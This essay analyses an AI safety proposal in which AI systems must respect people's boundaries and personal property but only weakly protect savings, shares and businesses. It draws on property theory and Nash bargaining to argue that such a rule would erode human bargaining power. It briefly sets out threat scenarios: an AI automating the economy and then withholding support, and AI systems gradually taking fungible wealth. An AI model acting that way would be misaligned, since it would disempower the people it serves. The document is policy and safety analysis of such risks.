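# Savings, shares and businesses as the source of human bargaining power when AI systems must respect only personal property

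## Boundaries, personal property and fungible wealth

Some AI safety researchers study boundaries, meaning lines around a person, a group or a holding that an AI system must not cross without consent. They hope such lines will be easier to specify for a powerful AI system than the whole of human morality. The human body is the clearest case, because a system that respected its boundary would not wound or poison anyone. Property is harder, because people own wedding rings and homes but also bank balances, pensions, shares and businesses, and a designer who wants an AI system to respect ownership has to decide whether all of these deserve the same protection.

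One answer is to protect property bound up with a person, such as a home or a ring, strongly and other property less. But this may leave exposed the holdings that give people bargaining power. Someone with savings can refuse a poor offer, wait for a better one or withhold money that others want, even if they have no attachment to any particular dollar or share.

### Boundaries around people

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea of boundaries in a series of posts that began in 2022. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his definition and much of what others built on it. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space, or of an abstract space such as cyberspace, so that what happens on one side has only limited effects on the other. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence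 around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network and a national border. He does not count every constraint or social norm as a boundary. He treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because he thinks they are probably a better basis for a working relationship between humanity and AI.

David "davidad" Dalrymple included boundaries in a full safety plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in December 2022. The plan would keep a highly capable system in a box and release only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet a set of safety criteria. One criterion is that a plan must not violate the natural boundaries of humans. The aim is deliberately modest. According to the compilation, davidad expected the approach to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, since a tumour grows inside the boundary.

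He was more specific in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a published Q&A. His ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. For the last of these, he suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI system could predict them well enough to model them as background characters. This aim comes closest of the three to bargaining, but he said he had not thought much about that direction. He also agreed that boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that a designer would probably have to specify things like clean air and clean water separately.

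Even the body's boundary is hard to protect correctly, because people sometimes consent to having it crossed. A surgeon has to cut the patient's skin to remove a tumour, and davidad worried that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation and the patient and surgeon would be unable to overrule it. He hoped that Critch's further idea of boundary protocols, which are agreed ways of letting someone across a boundary, would handle such cases, but he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

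He made these statements at an earlier stage of his work. He directed Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, and announced in April 2026 that he was leaving. *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes his move to a different approach to alignment. Nora Ammann is now Programme Director and presents the revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*.

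A commenter on the compilation objected that an AI system could automate the entire economy, wait until people could no longer run things for themselves, and then stop maintaining the machines that keep them alive. People would die without the system having crossed anyone's boundary. The compiler replied that if the system had agreed to support people, breaking that agreement would be theft. That may be right, but it only helps people who have such an agreement, and people tend to get agreements when they have something to offer or withhold.

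Another commenter under davidad's dialogue pointed out a difficulty with extending the boundary to what people own. One might expect a human body to have a single intuitive boundary, but property rights and the sovereignty of a town have several possible boundaries. Somebody has to choose among them, since culture, local law and custom set them differently from place to place. The commenter saw an advantage in this, because developers could build systems that match the boundaries the law already protects. The contrast with bodies is a matter of degree (the same comment asks when a foetus gets a boundary of its own, and how much ethanol one may feed someone before crossing theirs). Critch's fence is an intermediate case, because the fence is a physical barrier but the family's right to the yard behind it comes from the law. Nobody can tell who owns a share in a company from physical facts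 alone, so someone must decide which property AI systems should respect and how firmly.

### Radin's distinction

*Property and Personhood*, by the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1982), offers a principle for that choice. Radin observes that most people own a few things they feel are almost part of themselves. Her test is whether money can make up for losing the thing. If a thief takes a wedding ring from a jeweller, the insurance money fully compensates the jeweller. If the thief takes it from a loving wearer, the price of a new ring does not restore what the wearer had, and perhaps no sum could. The ring is personal property for the wearer and fungible property for the jeweller, who holds it only to sell. Money is the purest fungible good, since people hold it almost entirely to buy other things and one dollar bill is as good as another. Radin's other examples of fungible property include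 the car on a dealer's lot, land in the hands of a developer and the flat that a commercial landlord lets out.

Radin's term "personal property" can mislead because she doesn't use it in the usual legal sense. For her, a house is a standard example of personal property, and cash is the standard example of property that is not personal. Lawyers ordinarily use the term for movable goods as opposed to land, so it would include cash and exclude houses.

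A thing is personal because of its owner's relation to it, so the same object can change category. An artificial body part is fungible when a hospital buys it and stops being fungible once a surgeon has put it into a patient. Radin excludes attachments, however strong, that a moral consensus regards as unhealthy. Her examples are the shoe fetishist and a "caricature capitalist" who cannot express her nature without controlling vast quantities of things and other people. Owners with such attachments keep their property, but it counts as fungible, and they lose only the claims that rest on its being personal.

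Most holdings lie between the extremes. *Reconstructing the World Trade Center* (Clark, 2005) describes Radin's theory as a continuum from stock certificates to photographs of loved ones. A holding's place on the continuum matters when claims conflict, because fungible property rights "can be overridden in some cases" in which personal ones cannot. *Property and Pragmatism* (Schnably, 1993) summarizes the theory as giving a tenant who lives in a flat a better claim than the landlord who holds it as an investment. The state might also need better reasons to take a family's home than to take investment land. The landlord and the investor still have rights, and Radin even allowed, in a passage that Clark quotes, that there can be a personhood interest in fungible property. She ranks personal claims higher because of a theory of what people need to be the particular persons they are.

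Radin also did not offer a formula for placing a holding on the scale. Schnably cites her later remark that each case requires a moral judgment. A judge can make such judgments one dispute at a time, but the designer of an AI system would have to make many of them in advance or trust the system to make them. Schnably's main criticism, that the consensus Radin relies on often does not exist, would apply either way.

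### Strong and weak protection

Saying that one holding gets more protection than another requires a definition of protection. The usual one in legal theory comes from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the thing without the holder's consent if they pay a value that an outside body sets, even if the holder would have demanded more.

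Both rules can apply to the same house. If Marshall wants to buy Taney's house, a property rule applies, and Taney can refuse to sell. If the government wants the house for a road, a liability rule applies. The government can take the house by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), and Taney gets the official valuation whether or not he agrees. Suppose the house's market value is $300,000, Taney would not willingly sell for less than $400,000, and Marshall would pay up to $450,000. Under the property rule, the two men settle on a price between $400,000 and $450,000, and Taney's freedom to refuse gives him a chance at some of the extra $50,000. Under the liability rule, he receives $300,000 and is, by his own reckoning, $100,000 worse off.

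Strong protection here means a property rule, under which nobody may take or change the holding without its owner's consent. Weak protection covers liability rules, which allow a taking if the owner is paid, and looser rules under which a good enough reason can justify a taking without payment. Calabresi and Melamed also describe inalienability, which forbids some or all sales even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Strong protection still leaves the owner free to sell everything.

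Existing law mostly varies the protection according to who is doing the taking. A private buyer needs Taney's consent and the government does not, and this holds for his home as much as for a vacant lot. Wright, in *Fundamental Property Rights*, notes that American law generally recognises no fundamental constitutional right to property against the government, of the kind that only a compelling state interest could override. Radin wanted the kind of property to count as well. She suggested, as Clark reports, that one might expect the law to shield a family home from the state by a property rule, or at least to make the state show a compelling interest and choose the least intrusive alternative. (The second version is less than strong protection, since a compelling enough reason would still defeat the owner.)

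### The personal-only rule and one household

Together, these ideas lead easily to a rule for AI systems, called here the personal-only rule. An AI system must treat personal property as it treats the body and leave it alone unless the owner consents. It may take or change fungible wealth without consent if it pays compensation or has a good enough reason. This is a possible design based on property theory and the literature on boundaries, and no known AI safety proposal adopts it. It is worth examining because someone who starts with the boundary around the person and asks how far it extends could naturally stop at personal property. The rule would also depart in an important way from existing law, under which a private party needs the owner's consent to take a bank balance just as much as to take a ring. It would give AI systems something like a power of eminent domain over all fungible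 wealth.

A couple might own the house they live in, a clock that belonged to a grandmother, some money in a bank, a pension, a few shares and a small shop they run together.

The house gets strong protection. An AI system could make offers for the site to build a data centre, and the couple could refuse them all. A second house that they let to tenants would not qualify, because they hold it as an investment. The clock also gets strong protection, although the same clock would not get it in an antique dealer's window.

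The couple's bank balance is completely fungible, so its protection is weak. But compensation means little here, because taking $20,000 in cash and paying back $20,000 leaves them where they were, apart from any delay. They lose money only if it is taken for a reason, without payment. The safety of their savings therefore depends almost entirely on which reasons count as good enough and who judges them.

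Compensation makes up for more of the loss when a system takes the couple's shares. They would receive the market price but lose their votes and any future rise in value. If the system took only their shares, they could buy identical ones the next morning, which is why such shares count as fungible. But if it took every share in the company at once, there would be none left to buy, and the cash would no longer replace what they had. An asset that one owner can replace in a working market may not be replaceable when all owners lose it together.

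By Radin's replacement test, the pension is fungible and its protection weak, because any other fund that paid the same income would serve the couple equally well. This classification is less obvious than it looks, since Radin also writes that an object can be bound up with someone's plans for her future self, and few holdings figure in people's plans as much as a pension does.

The shop divides the theorists. Its stock and the money in its till are fungible. What about the business itself, which the couple built up and hope to leave to their children? Radin conceded that a factory owner's being might "perhaps" be bound up with a particular factory "to some degree", and Clark complains that she then dropped the subject. Clark thinks a family business can express a person as fully as a home does. Her evidence includes the electronics dealers of Radio Row in New York, whose premises the Port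 Authority wanted to condemn to make way for the World Trade Center. They marched through the neighbourhood with a coffin labelled "Here Lies Mr. Small Businessman". If Clark is right, the couple's shop moves some way towards the strong end of the scale, though her argument would do little for a shareholder who has never set foot in the place. (Holdings that belong to a company, with no single person behind them, raise separate questions.)

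So the couple can refuse to part with the house and the clock. But everything else they could live on for a few months has weak protection, except possibly the shop.

### Wealth as a recorded claim

Weak protection matters more for these holdings because they are claims on other parties rather than physical objects. A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes the couple, evidenced by an entry in the bank's records. Shares usually work in a similar way. An investor who buys through a broker commonly holds a claim that the broker records, and the broker's own holding is an entry in the books of a larger institution. A pension is a claim on a fund or an employer.

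A claim of this kind can disappear or become useless when an intermediary changes an entry, freezes an account or carries out an instruction, without anyone touching the owner or entering the owner's home. The closest thing to a barrier among Critch's examples is the firewall, but it surrounds the bank's network and stops only intruders. The bank designed its system to accept payment orders that arrive with the right credentials. An AI system that checked its plans for breaches of skin, walls and firewalls could therefore find none in a plan that emptied the account. To protect the balance, a designer would need a rule about the records themselves that specifies whose consent each change requires.

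A house is different in practice, even though title to it may also be an entry in a register. Anyone who wants to use it eventually has to enter it, which means crossing a physical boundary as well as a legal one. Location can also protect fungible wealth. If the couple keep $500 in a kitchen drawer, the notes are as fungible as any others, but an AI system could not send a machine in to collect them without crossing the strongly protected boundary of the home. The home no longer protects the money once they deposit it in the bank.

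## The case for protecting fungible wealth strongly

Suppose a company that runs AI systems makes the couple a poor offer for their shop. They can turn it down if they have something else to live on, and they can hold out for more if the company needs the shop and cannot easily find another. Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to get better terms by refusing, waiting or withholding something. The couple's house gives them some leverage because they pay no rent while they wait. The grandmother's clock gives them almost none unless they sell it, because they need money for food, medicine and a lawyer's fees.

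The case against the personal-only rule generalises from examples like this one:

1. A person has leverage only if they have something to live on while they refuse an offer, or something that the other side wants and they can withhold.
2. For most owners, what serves these purposes is mainly fungible wealth.
3. Weak protection lets an AI system move fungible wealth without its owner's real consent.
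4. Many small transfers can add up to most of what people own.
5. Therefore, under the personal-only rule, people can lose their leverage while all their personal property stays where it is.

The third premise is the hardest to dispute, because weak protection by definition permits taking without consent. The word "real" accounts for owners who agree to sell only because the system could take their property anyway. The first premise is partly empirical, and studies of savings and bargaining are evidence about how much leverage wealth gives.

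The second premise is open to doubt today, because most people of working age rely on their labour. An employer who needs them will pay to keep them, whatever their savings. Votes, family and public benefits also help people refuse bad offers. But labour gives leverage only while somebody needs it, and a strike achieves little against an employer whose AI systems can do the same work at lower cost. So the premise becomes stronger as AI systems replace more human work. It never becomes true of people who own next to nothing, and strong protection for fungible wealth would not directly help them.

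The fourth premise depends on the terms of the transfers. If an AI system took 1% of a household's savings each month without payment, each time for a reason that looked good enough by itself, about 30% would remain after ten years. A defender of weak protection can answer that savings also grow, and that the rule could cap the total taken. If the system paid the market price each time, the household would not get poorer, but it would exchange its shares and businesses for cash. If most households did the same, they could be richer than ever and own very little of what produces the economy's income. This would be relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of economic influence even if they grow richer in absolute terms.

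Someone could accept all four premises and still doubt that strong protection is the remedy, because it would also require AI systems and the people who control them to honour the stronger rule. Some critics think they would not honour it.

### Disagreement payoffs

Game theory makes the first premise more exact. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that they would not settle for one deal if another were better for both, that they would gain equally if their positions were symmetrical, and that removing deals they would not have chosen anyway would not change their choice. Nash proved that only one solution meets all three conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains.

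Each person's gain is measured from their disagreement payoff, which is what they have if they strike no bargain. Say a human and an AI side (an AI system, or a company that runs one) can produce 100 together. The human's disagreement payoff is h and the AI side's is a. If the human's share is x, the gains are x − h and 100 − x − a. Their product is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives:

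human's share = h + (100 − h − a)/2

Each side gets its disagreement payoff, and the two split the rest equally. If neither has anything to fall back on, h and a are both 0 and the human gets 50. If the human would have 30 without a deal and the AI side would have nothing, the human gets 30 + 70/2 = 65. If the human would have nothing and the AI side would have 60, the human gets only 40/2 = 20. The economist Rasmusen's intuition for the equal split is that whoever stands to get the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

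The formula fits best when the owner must give up the disagreement payoff to agree. If the shop earns the couple 30 and they would have to close it to join a venture worth 100, their share of the venture is 65. Savings work less directly, because the couple keep them whether they agree or not. If an extra dollar were worth as much to a poor household as to a rich one, savings of 30 would make the couple better off by 30 with or without a deal, so they would still get 50 of the 100.

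But an extra dollar is usually worth more to someone with little money. Nash noted that money is a good enough measure of satisfaction only where satisfaction rises roughly linearly with it. Suppose the human's satisfaction rises with the square root of their total money, while the AI side values every unit equally and gets nothing without a deal. Nash's solution then gives a human with no savings about 33 of the 100. A human with savings of 30 gets about 45, and one with savings of 100 gets about 48. Savings therefore raise h if h measures how well the person would live without a deal. Most of the benefit comes from the first 30, which suggests that a modest reserve improves a person's bargaining position more than further wealth does.

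Savings also let people wait during a negotiation. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed two models in which the sides take turns making offers. In one, the sides want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might collapse. As these pressures become very small, the result in both models approaches Nash's solution, provided one picks the right disagreement point for each. In the impatience model, that point depends on how each side lives while the talks go on, and a household with six months of expenses in the bank lives much as before.

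Treating an alternative as h can give the wrong answer if someone has to leave the talks to get it. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that such an option should not affect the deal unless the bargainer would take it. A human who expects 50 from a deal would not leave for 30, so the AI side can ignore the threat and the human gets 50, where the formula gives 65. The same reasoning can also help the human. If the AI side could leave for 60, it would have to receive 60 in the deal, but the human would keep 40, which is twice what the formula gives. In the laboratory, this prediction did well against the conventional one. Small savings therefore help a human bargain more by supporting them during the talks than by giving them a reason to leave.

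Nash also assumed that the two sides are equally skilled bargainers and know each other's preferences, but an AI system might well be the better negotiator. Suppose the human gets only a fifth of what is left after the disagreement payoffs, instead of half. With a = 0, the human gets 30 + 14 = 44 if h = 30, but only 20 if h = 0. The disagreement payoff of 30 therefore adds 24 to what the human gets, compared with 15 when the two are equally skilled. Even someone who lost every negotiation completely would still get h. People who expect to be the weaker negotiator therefore have more reason to care about what they could live on without a deal.

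The assumption in Nash's 1950 analysis that matters most for the personal-only rule is that neither side can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Strong protection comes close to guaranteeing this for property, but weak protection does not. Suppose an AI side with a good enough reason could take over the shop, along with its income of 30, and pay nothing. Then h would fall from 30 to 0, a would rise from 0 to 30, and the couple's share of the venture would drop from 65 to 35. The AI side might not have to take the shop to get this result, since the couple would know that it could. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargains that involve threats, and weak protection gives AI systems a lawful threat to make.

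### Waiting and withholding

Having something to live on raises h, the owner's payoff if there is no agreement, but it does not lower a, the AI side's payoff in that case. An owner can lower a only by withholding something the AI side needs.

When the human has nothing to fall back on and the AI side has a fallback of 60, the human gets 20. Suppose the human now owns a plot of land with the only grid connection that the AI side can use. If the human's refusal would cut the AI side's fallback from 60 to 10, the human's share rises to 45. If an equally good plot is for sale next door, the fallback stays at 60 and the human's share stays at 20, even though the human owns the same land. The land could have the same market value in both cases.

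Money works badly for this because it is fungible. If the couple refuse to lend their $20,000 to a company building data centres, the company can borrow the same amount from someone else at nearly the same rate. Many savers acting together could put more pressure on it, and so could shareholders who vote as a block or the owner of a business that has no close substitute. But an AI side that already owned enough capital would not need to borrow from people, so their savings would give them no way to put pressure on it, however securely they owned them. The savings would still let people decline its offers for as long as the money lasted and somebody was willing to sell them what they needed.

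### Compensation

Compensation at the market price can leave an owner worse off. In the earlier example, Taney lost out because he valued his home at more than its market price. An owner with no attachment to the property can lose out too.

Suppose an owner values an asset at its market price of 100, and an AI company values it at 160 because it fits something the company is building. A sale creates 60 of value. If both sides measure their gains in money, Nash's bargaining solution splits this equally, at a price of 130. If the company can force a sale at the market price, the owner receives 100, which a court would call full compensation. But the owner has lost the right to refuse and receives 30 less than in a bargain.

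The company gets this result even if the two sides negotiate and sign a contract. Once it may take the asset for 100, it is sure to gain 60 even without the owner's agreement, so its disagreement payoff is 60. That is all the value there is to divide, so the owner's share is 0 + (60 − 0 − 60)/2 = 0 and the price is still 100.

To award 130 instead, an official would need to know what the asset is worth to the company, which has an incentive to understate it. Even a correct award would cover only the price, while an owner who can refuse to sell can also ask for other things, such as jobs for the present staff or a promise not to use the site for a purpose the owner objects to. After the sale, the owner has nothing left that the company needs, and so is in a weaker position in the next negotiation.

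Compensation does preserve part of the owner's leverage, because 100 in cash is something to live on while refusing other offers. What it removes is the hold over this particular buyer. Weak protection therefore does its greatest damage to the holdings that other people need most, such as a business with no substitute or a large block of voting shares, even when the system pays for everything it takes. (An owner can also use the right to refuse to hold up a project that would benefit many people, which is one of the main reasons for wanting weaker protection.)

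### Why fungibility helps

Radin gave fungible property less weight because an equal sum can replace it. In a dispute, this is an advantage. Fungible wealth can pay for a year without wages, a move to another town or a lawyer to resist a claim, while someone with an heirloom would first have to find a buyer. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, described how this helps political dissidents. In a free market, he wrote, "it is enough to have the funds". The suppliers who sold paper to the *Wall Street Journal* were just as willing to sell it to the communist *Daily Worker*.

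Nash's example of barter shows how money helps a person who has what others want. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Bill values Jack's things highly but has little to offer that Jack cares much about. Without money, the solution is for Bill to give up everything except the box in return for the pen, the toy and the knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If they could also use money, and the same figures were money values, they would trade only the things that the other person values more. Bill would give Jack the book and a payment of 9 for the pen, the toy and the knife. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each of them would gain 9.

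An owner can turn personal property into money by selling it or borrowing against it, but the proceeds are fungible wealth, which the personal-only rule protects only weakly. If the couple sell the clock to pay a lawyer, the money lacks the strong protection the clock had. They can stay in their house during a dispute, but they cannot spend any of its value without first turning it into weakly protected money. For a household whose wealth is mostly its home, this seriously limits what strong protection of the home achieves.

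### Dispersed property and dispersed power

Bargaining theory deals with one owner at a time. According to a much older argument, the distribution of property across a society determines who holds power in it. On that view, there is reason to worry even about transfers that individual households would barely notice.

James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), attributed the English civil war to a shift in who owned the land. He thought that people depend on riches out of necessity, because "he who wants bread is his servant that will feed him", and that a man who feeds a whole people therefore rules them. In his examples, the government is an absolute monarchy where one man owns about three quarters of the land, a mixed monarchy where a nobility owns that proportion, and a commonwealth where ownership is so widely spread that no small group outweighs the rest. Thomas Hobbes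 had traced political power to the sword. Harrington replied that an army has a great belly and must be fed, so command of it eventually goes to whoever owns the pasture.

This supports the first premise and extends it to politics, but Harrington had doubts about money. He held that property needs a root to support political power, and that money has none and is always "upon the wing". He made an exception for places with little land that live mainly by trade, such as Holland and Genoa, where he thought treasure could count for as much as land. Modern economies are closer to his Holland than to his England, but his distinction still suggests that shares and businesses, which produce what people need, matter more for power than cash does. In his view, people who had been paid in full for all their shares might not be safe.

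He also did not think that ownership would stay dispersed if the law merely stopped people from taking it. He thought a statute that let the English nobility sell their estates had broken the pillars of the throne. His remedy was an agrarian law. Liberty Fund, a publisher of classic political texts, quotes him defining it as a permanent distribution of land that keeps any man or small group from overpowering the whole people by their possessions. Strong protection of property would do less to keep ownership dispersed, because every owner would remain free to sell.

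Friedman made a version of the argument for industrial economies. He wrote that political power tends to concentrate, but a large economy can have many independent centres of wealth, since a new fortune does not have to come at the expense of an old one. Economic power can check political power if different people hold the two. His main example is the funding of radical movements, which in capitalist countries typically began with money from a few wealthy patrons, such as Friedrich Engels. A movement did not need to convince most wealthy people to get started. In a socialist state, the only people with large sums would be high officials, who would be unlikely to fund campaigns against the system.

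Friedman's example of the patron shows that wealth can protect people who do not own it, but it concerns a few rich people with different opinions and gives little reason to protect an ordinary household's savings. His simplest model of a market is more relevant to such households. In it, each household can always produce what it needs for itself, so it never has to accept an exchange that makes it worse off. Hardly any modern household can feed and clothe itself by its own work, but savings are one of the few things that could still let it refuse a bad exchange, at least for a while.

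Friedman thought history suggested that capitalism was necessary for political freedom but clearly not sufficient, and he listed Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia among the countries that had private enterprise without political freedom. In favour of markets, he cited the screenwriter Dalton Trumbo, who wrote an Oscar-winning film under a false name because a producer wanted the best script he could get. But the private film industry had blacklisted Trumbo in the first place, which shows that independent owners can act together against a person. AI systems that manage wealth for many different owners might also make the same decision about somebody, even if no one told them to coordinate.

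Friedrich Hayek's view is the hardest to reconcile with the argument in premises, because he denied that each person needs wealth of their own. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) wrote that private property is the most important guarantee of freedom, and that this is almost as true for people who own none. He reasoned that nobody has complete power over anyone else when many people who act independently control the means of production. He argued that a member of a small minority who owns nothing is freer where other members own property and can employ him than he would be with a nominal share in communal property. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he wrote that a person with almost nothing beyond personal belongings such as clothing can be free, as long as property is dispersed enough that no particular person is the only one who can employ him or supply what he needs.

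The free person Hayek describes owns roughly what the personal-only rule guarantees. On his view, one household could lose all its savings and still be free, because it could deal with many other owners. The same loss would be dangerous if nearly every household suffered it and one AI system, or several that acted alike, came to control the wealth. This is a reason to look at the total of all transfers, because the danger would be missed if each transfer were judged separately.

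Hayek's argument also depends on owners having their own reasons to deal with people who have no property. Employers need their labor, and shops want the wages they spend. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, a person with no property could have nothing that any owner wanted, however many independent owners there were. Dispersed ownership would still protect that person from a single master, but they would need money to get anything from the owners except through generosity. The second premise is therefore stronger in such an economy than in the one Hayek described.

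## The case for weaker protection of fungible wealth

Strong protection for all wealth would not help people who own nothing and whose labour nobody needs, because every owner could still refuse to feed them. Defenders of weaker protection can accept that savings, shares and businesses give people bargaining power, but they add that this is always power over somebody and see no reason to protect all of it as firmly as a person's home. Their arguments are mostly about legislatures and courts, and reasons for giving a legislature some latitude do not by themselves justify giving an AI system the same latitude.

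### Tenants and landlords

Radin applied her ranking of claims to rent control. Suppose a landlord who holds a flat as an investment wants to raise the rent beyond what a long-term tenant can pay. Iacobucci (1995), in *Rent Control*, quotes Radin's view that most people would feel the tenant's claim to stay is stronger than the landlord's claim to choose the terms and keep a high profit. Eviction would end the tenant's daily contact with her neighbours, her friends and the local school. A lower rent would cost the landlord money, which other money can replace.

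This ranking settles conflicts between claims, so it gives no reason to interfere with fungible property when no personal interest opposes it. Radin also limited it to people who already live in a place, since she did not think would-be tenants had a similarly strong claim. She thought rent control was easiest to justify where tenants are too poor to stay at market rents, landlords hold the buildings purely to make money, and the loss of efficiency is small.

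The personal interest need not be an interest in property. Schnably argues that the theory could also support a law requiring shopping centre owners to admit protesters. Clark quotes Radin defending minimum wages and limits on working hours as ways to recognise what work means to people apart from its price.

Radin argued that the landlord can be made to bear the cost, even though the government could instead tax everyone and subsidise the tenant. In her view, a government that owes everyone equal respect cannot permit a form of fungible property that makes full self-development impossible for one class and is not necessary to the development of its holders. If it has permitted such property by mistake, she argued, it owes the holders no compensation for correcting the mistake, just as it would owe none to slaveholders. A commission of inquiry in Ontario proposed a milder approach, with rent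 limits that would still let landlords earn what comparable investments with similar risks earned.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein objected that a principle favouring people who are already in place could also justify exclusionary zoning, or barriers to immigrants like his own grandparents. Iacobucci suspects that sympathy for the sitting tenant has little to do with personhood. People may simply count losing something as worse than never getting it. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar and let them trade. About 90% of each group kept what they had, though a mug they had just received could hardly have become part of who they were. But this bias is an incomplete explanation, because it should also produce some sympathy for the landlord, who stands to lose his existing right to charge the market rent.

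Another objection is that people can become attached to property that was wrongly acquired. Radin, in *Time, Possession, and Alienation*, holds that a claim to a thing grows stronger as the holder becomes bound up with it and weaker as the holder withdraws from it. This fits the tenant and an absentee landlord well. But *Atrocity, Entitlement, and Personhood*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that such claims often derive from violence and other harmful acts by which people acquired and held property. For example, a family could become deeply attached to land that its ancestors seized.

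Even without these objections, Radin's argument supports something narrower than the personal-only rule. It would justify putting a tenant's home ahead of a landlord's income, but it would not justify letting an AI system take that income whenever the purpose seemed good enough, still less to benefit the company running the system. A designer who wanted to protect the tenant's home would also have to protect some of her money, because if she pays her rent from a bank balance, taking that balance would evict her as surely as a higher rent would.

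### Rawls and Tomasi on productive assets

The philosopher John Rawls made a similar distinction for a different reason. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he listed basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and the right to vote, which a society may not trade away for greater wealth. He included the right to hold personal property but left out the right to own means of production, such as factories and farmland.

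Rawls explained the choice in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He considered a liberty basic if citizens need it to develop and exercise two moral powers: a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life good. Personal property passes this test because it gives people enough of a material basis for independence and self-respect. Rawls thought private ownership of productive assets did not pass, and neither did a right to share in controlling them under social ownership. A society could choose between private and social ownership based on its history and conditions, as long as the result satisfied the rest of his theory.

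Radin and Rawls define "personal property" differently. Her test is whether money could replace the thing, and his is whether the thing supports independence. A bank balance that would feed a household for six months fails her test but seems likely to pass his, since few possessions do more for independence. Someone could therefore agree with Rawls about factories and still reject a rule that protects modest savings only weakly.

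Rawls also worried about who would control productive assets. One of the two systems he thought could be just was a property-owning democracy, in which laws keep ownership of capital widely spread so that a small group cannot control the economy and, through it, politics. He held that owners have no basic liberty to keep their shares if the legislature decides otherwise. But he also held that people are entitled to what they acquire under fair public rules, so his view does not support a private party or an AI system that sets those rules aside.

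John Tomasi, a political philosopher, replied in *Free Market Fairness* (2012). He accepts much of Rawls's framework, including its concern for the least well-off, but argues that economic liberties belong on the list of basic liberties for the same reasons as the others. His example is Amy, who drops out of college, works as a pet groomer and eventually opens her own shop. Running the shop is a large part of how she directs her life. Rawls already treated the free choice of an occupation as basic, and Tomasi sees no good reason to protect Amy's freedom to work in someone else's shop but not her freedom to own one. He argues similarly for decisions about saving and investing, because they express what people care about and how much risk they will accept.

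A follower of Rawls can answer that not every citizen needs the liberty to own a business, because many people live full and self-directed lives without owning one. But many people also live full lives without religion, so the same argument would count against religious freedom, which Rawls considered a basic liberty. A better answer is that owning a business, unlike praying, gives Amy authority over other people. Whether that difference is large enough to matter depends on how easily her employees could leave.

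Tomasi's argument would help the couple with the small shop more than Clark's does. Clark relies on what owners have put into a business over time. Tomasi's reasons would also cover a shop that the couple opened last month and plan to sell in three years, because that choice is part of running their lives. His reasons apply much less strongly to a pension fund that picks shares for people who never look at the list, although saving for a pension is still their own decision. Tomasi does not treat economic liberty as absolute, since he accepts taxes that pay for a social minimum. He and Rawls therefore disagree about how good a reason the state needs to limit it, and neither thinks that the state always needs the owner's consent.

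### Property as power over other people

Unlike Rawls and Tomasi, who ask what ownership does for owners, Hale (1923) examined its effects on everyone else in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. Robert Hale, who taught law at Columbia, was responding to an economist who thought that a government would coerce people very little if it protected property and otherwise left them alone.

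Hale pointed out that protecting property means forcing everyone except the owner to leave a thing alone, even if they would use it peacefully. The owner can lift this duty for anyone who meets his terms. No law forbids a worker with no money to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any food that somebody else owns. He would need land to grow food or equipment to make goods to sell, and other people own both. To eat, he therefore has to work for one of them. Hale concluded that property law coerces people into working for factory owners.

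The coercion is mutual, because workers can withhold their labour and customers can withhold their cash. What each side gets depends on how much trouble it can cause the other by refusing to deal. Hale described income as the price people receive for not using their coercive weapons. He compared a factory's customers with smokers who pay a tobacco tax. Both could avoid paying by going without the product, but he didn't think that made either payment voluntary.

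Strong protection for all wealth preserves low disagreement payoffs as well as high ones. A disagreement payoff is what a party gets without a deal, and in Nash's bargaining solution the parties split equally whatever is left after these payoffs. Suppose an owner and a worker can produce 100 together, and without a deal the owner would have 60 and the worker nothing. The worker's share is then 20. If a law taxes idle capital to support people who are out of work, and this lowers the owner's disagreement payoff to 40 and raises the worker's to 20, the worker's share rises to 20 + 40/2 = 40. If nobody could move the owner's wealth without the owner's consent, no such law could operate, and the worker's share would stay at 20.

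Hale did not think this made property wrong. He wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and he accepted that many unequal incomes encourage useful production. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post on the Substack *Bleeding Heart Libertarian*, progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives now both use his argument to condemn capitalism, a stronger conclusion than Hale drew in 1923.

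Hale also made a point that counts against handing the power to an AI system. He wrote that if the law transferred control of a plant from its owner to public officials or a union, the amount of constraint would stay the same but different people would exercise it. Similarly, when an AI system takes a block of shares, the power that came with them passes to whoever controls the system. If that is a company that already owns a great deal, the people on the other side of the bargain may be worse off than they were under the old shareholders. Hale's argument favours moving bargaining power towards people who have little of it, and the personal-only rule does not ensure that wealth moves that way.

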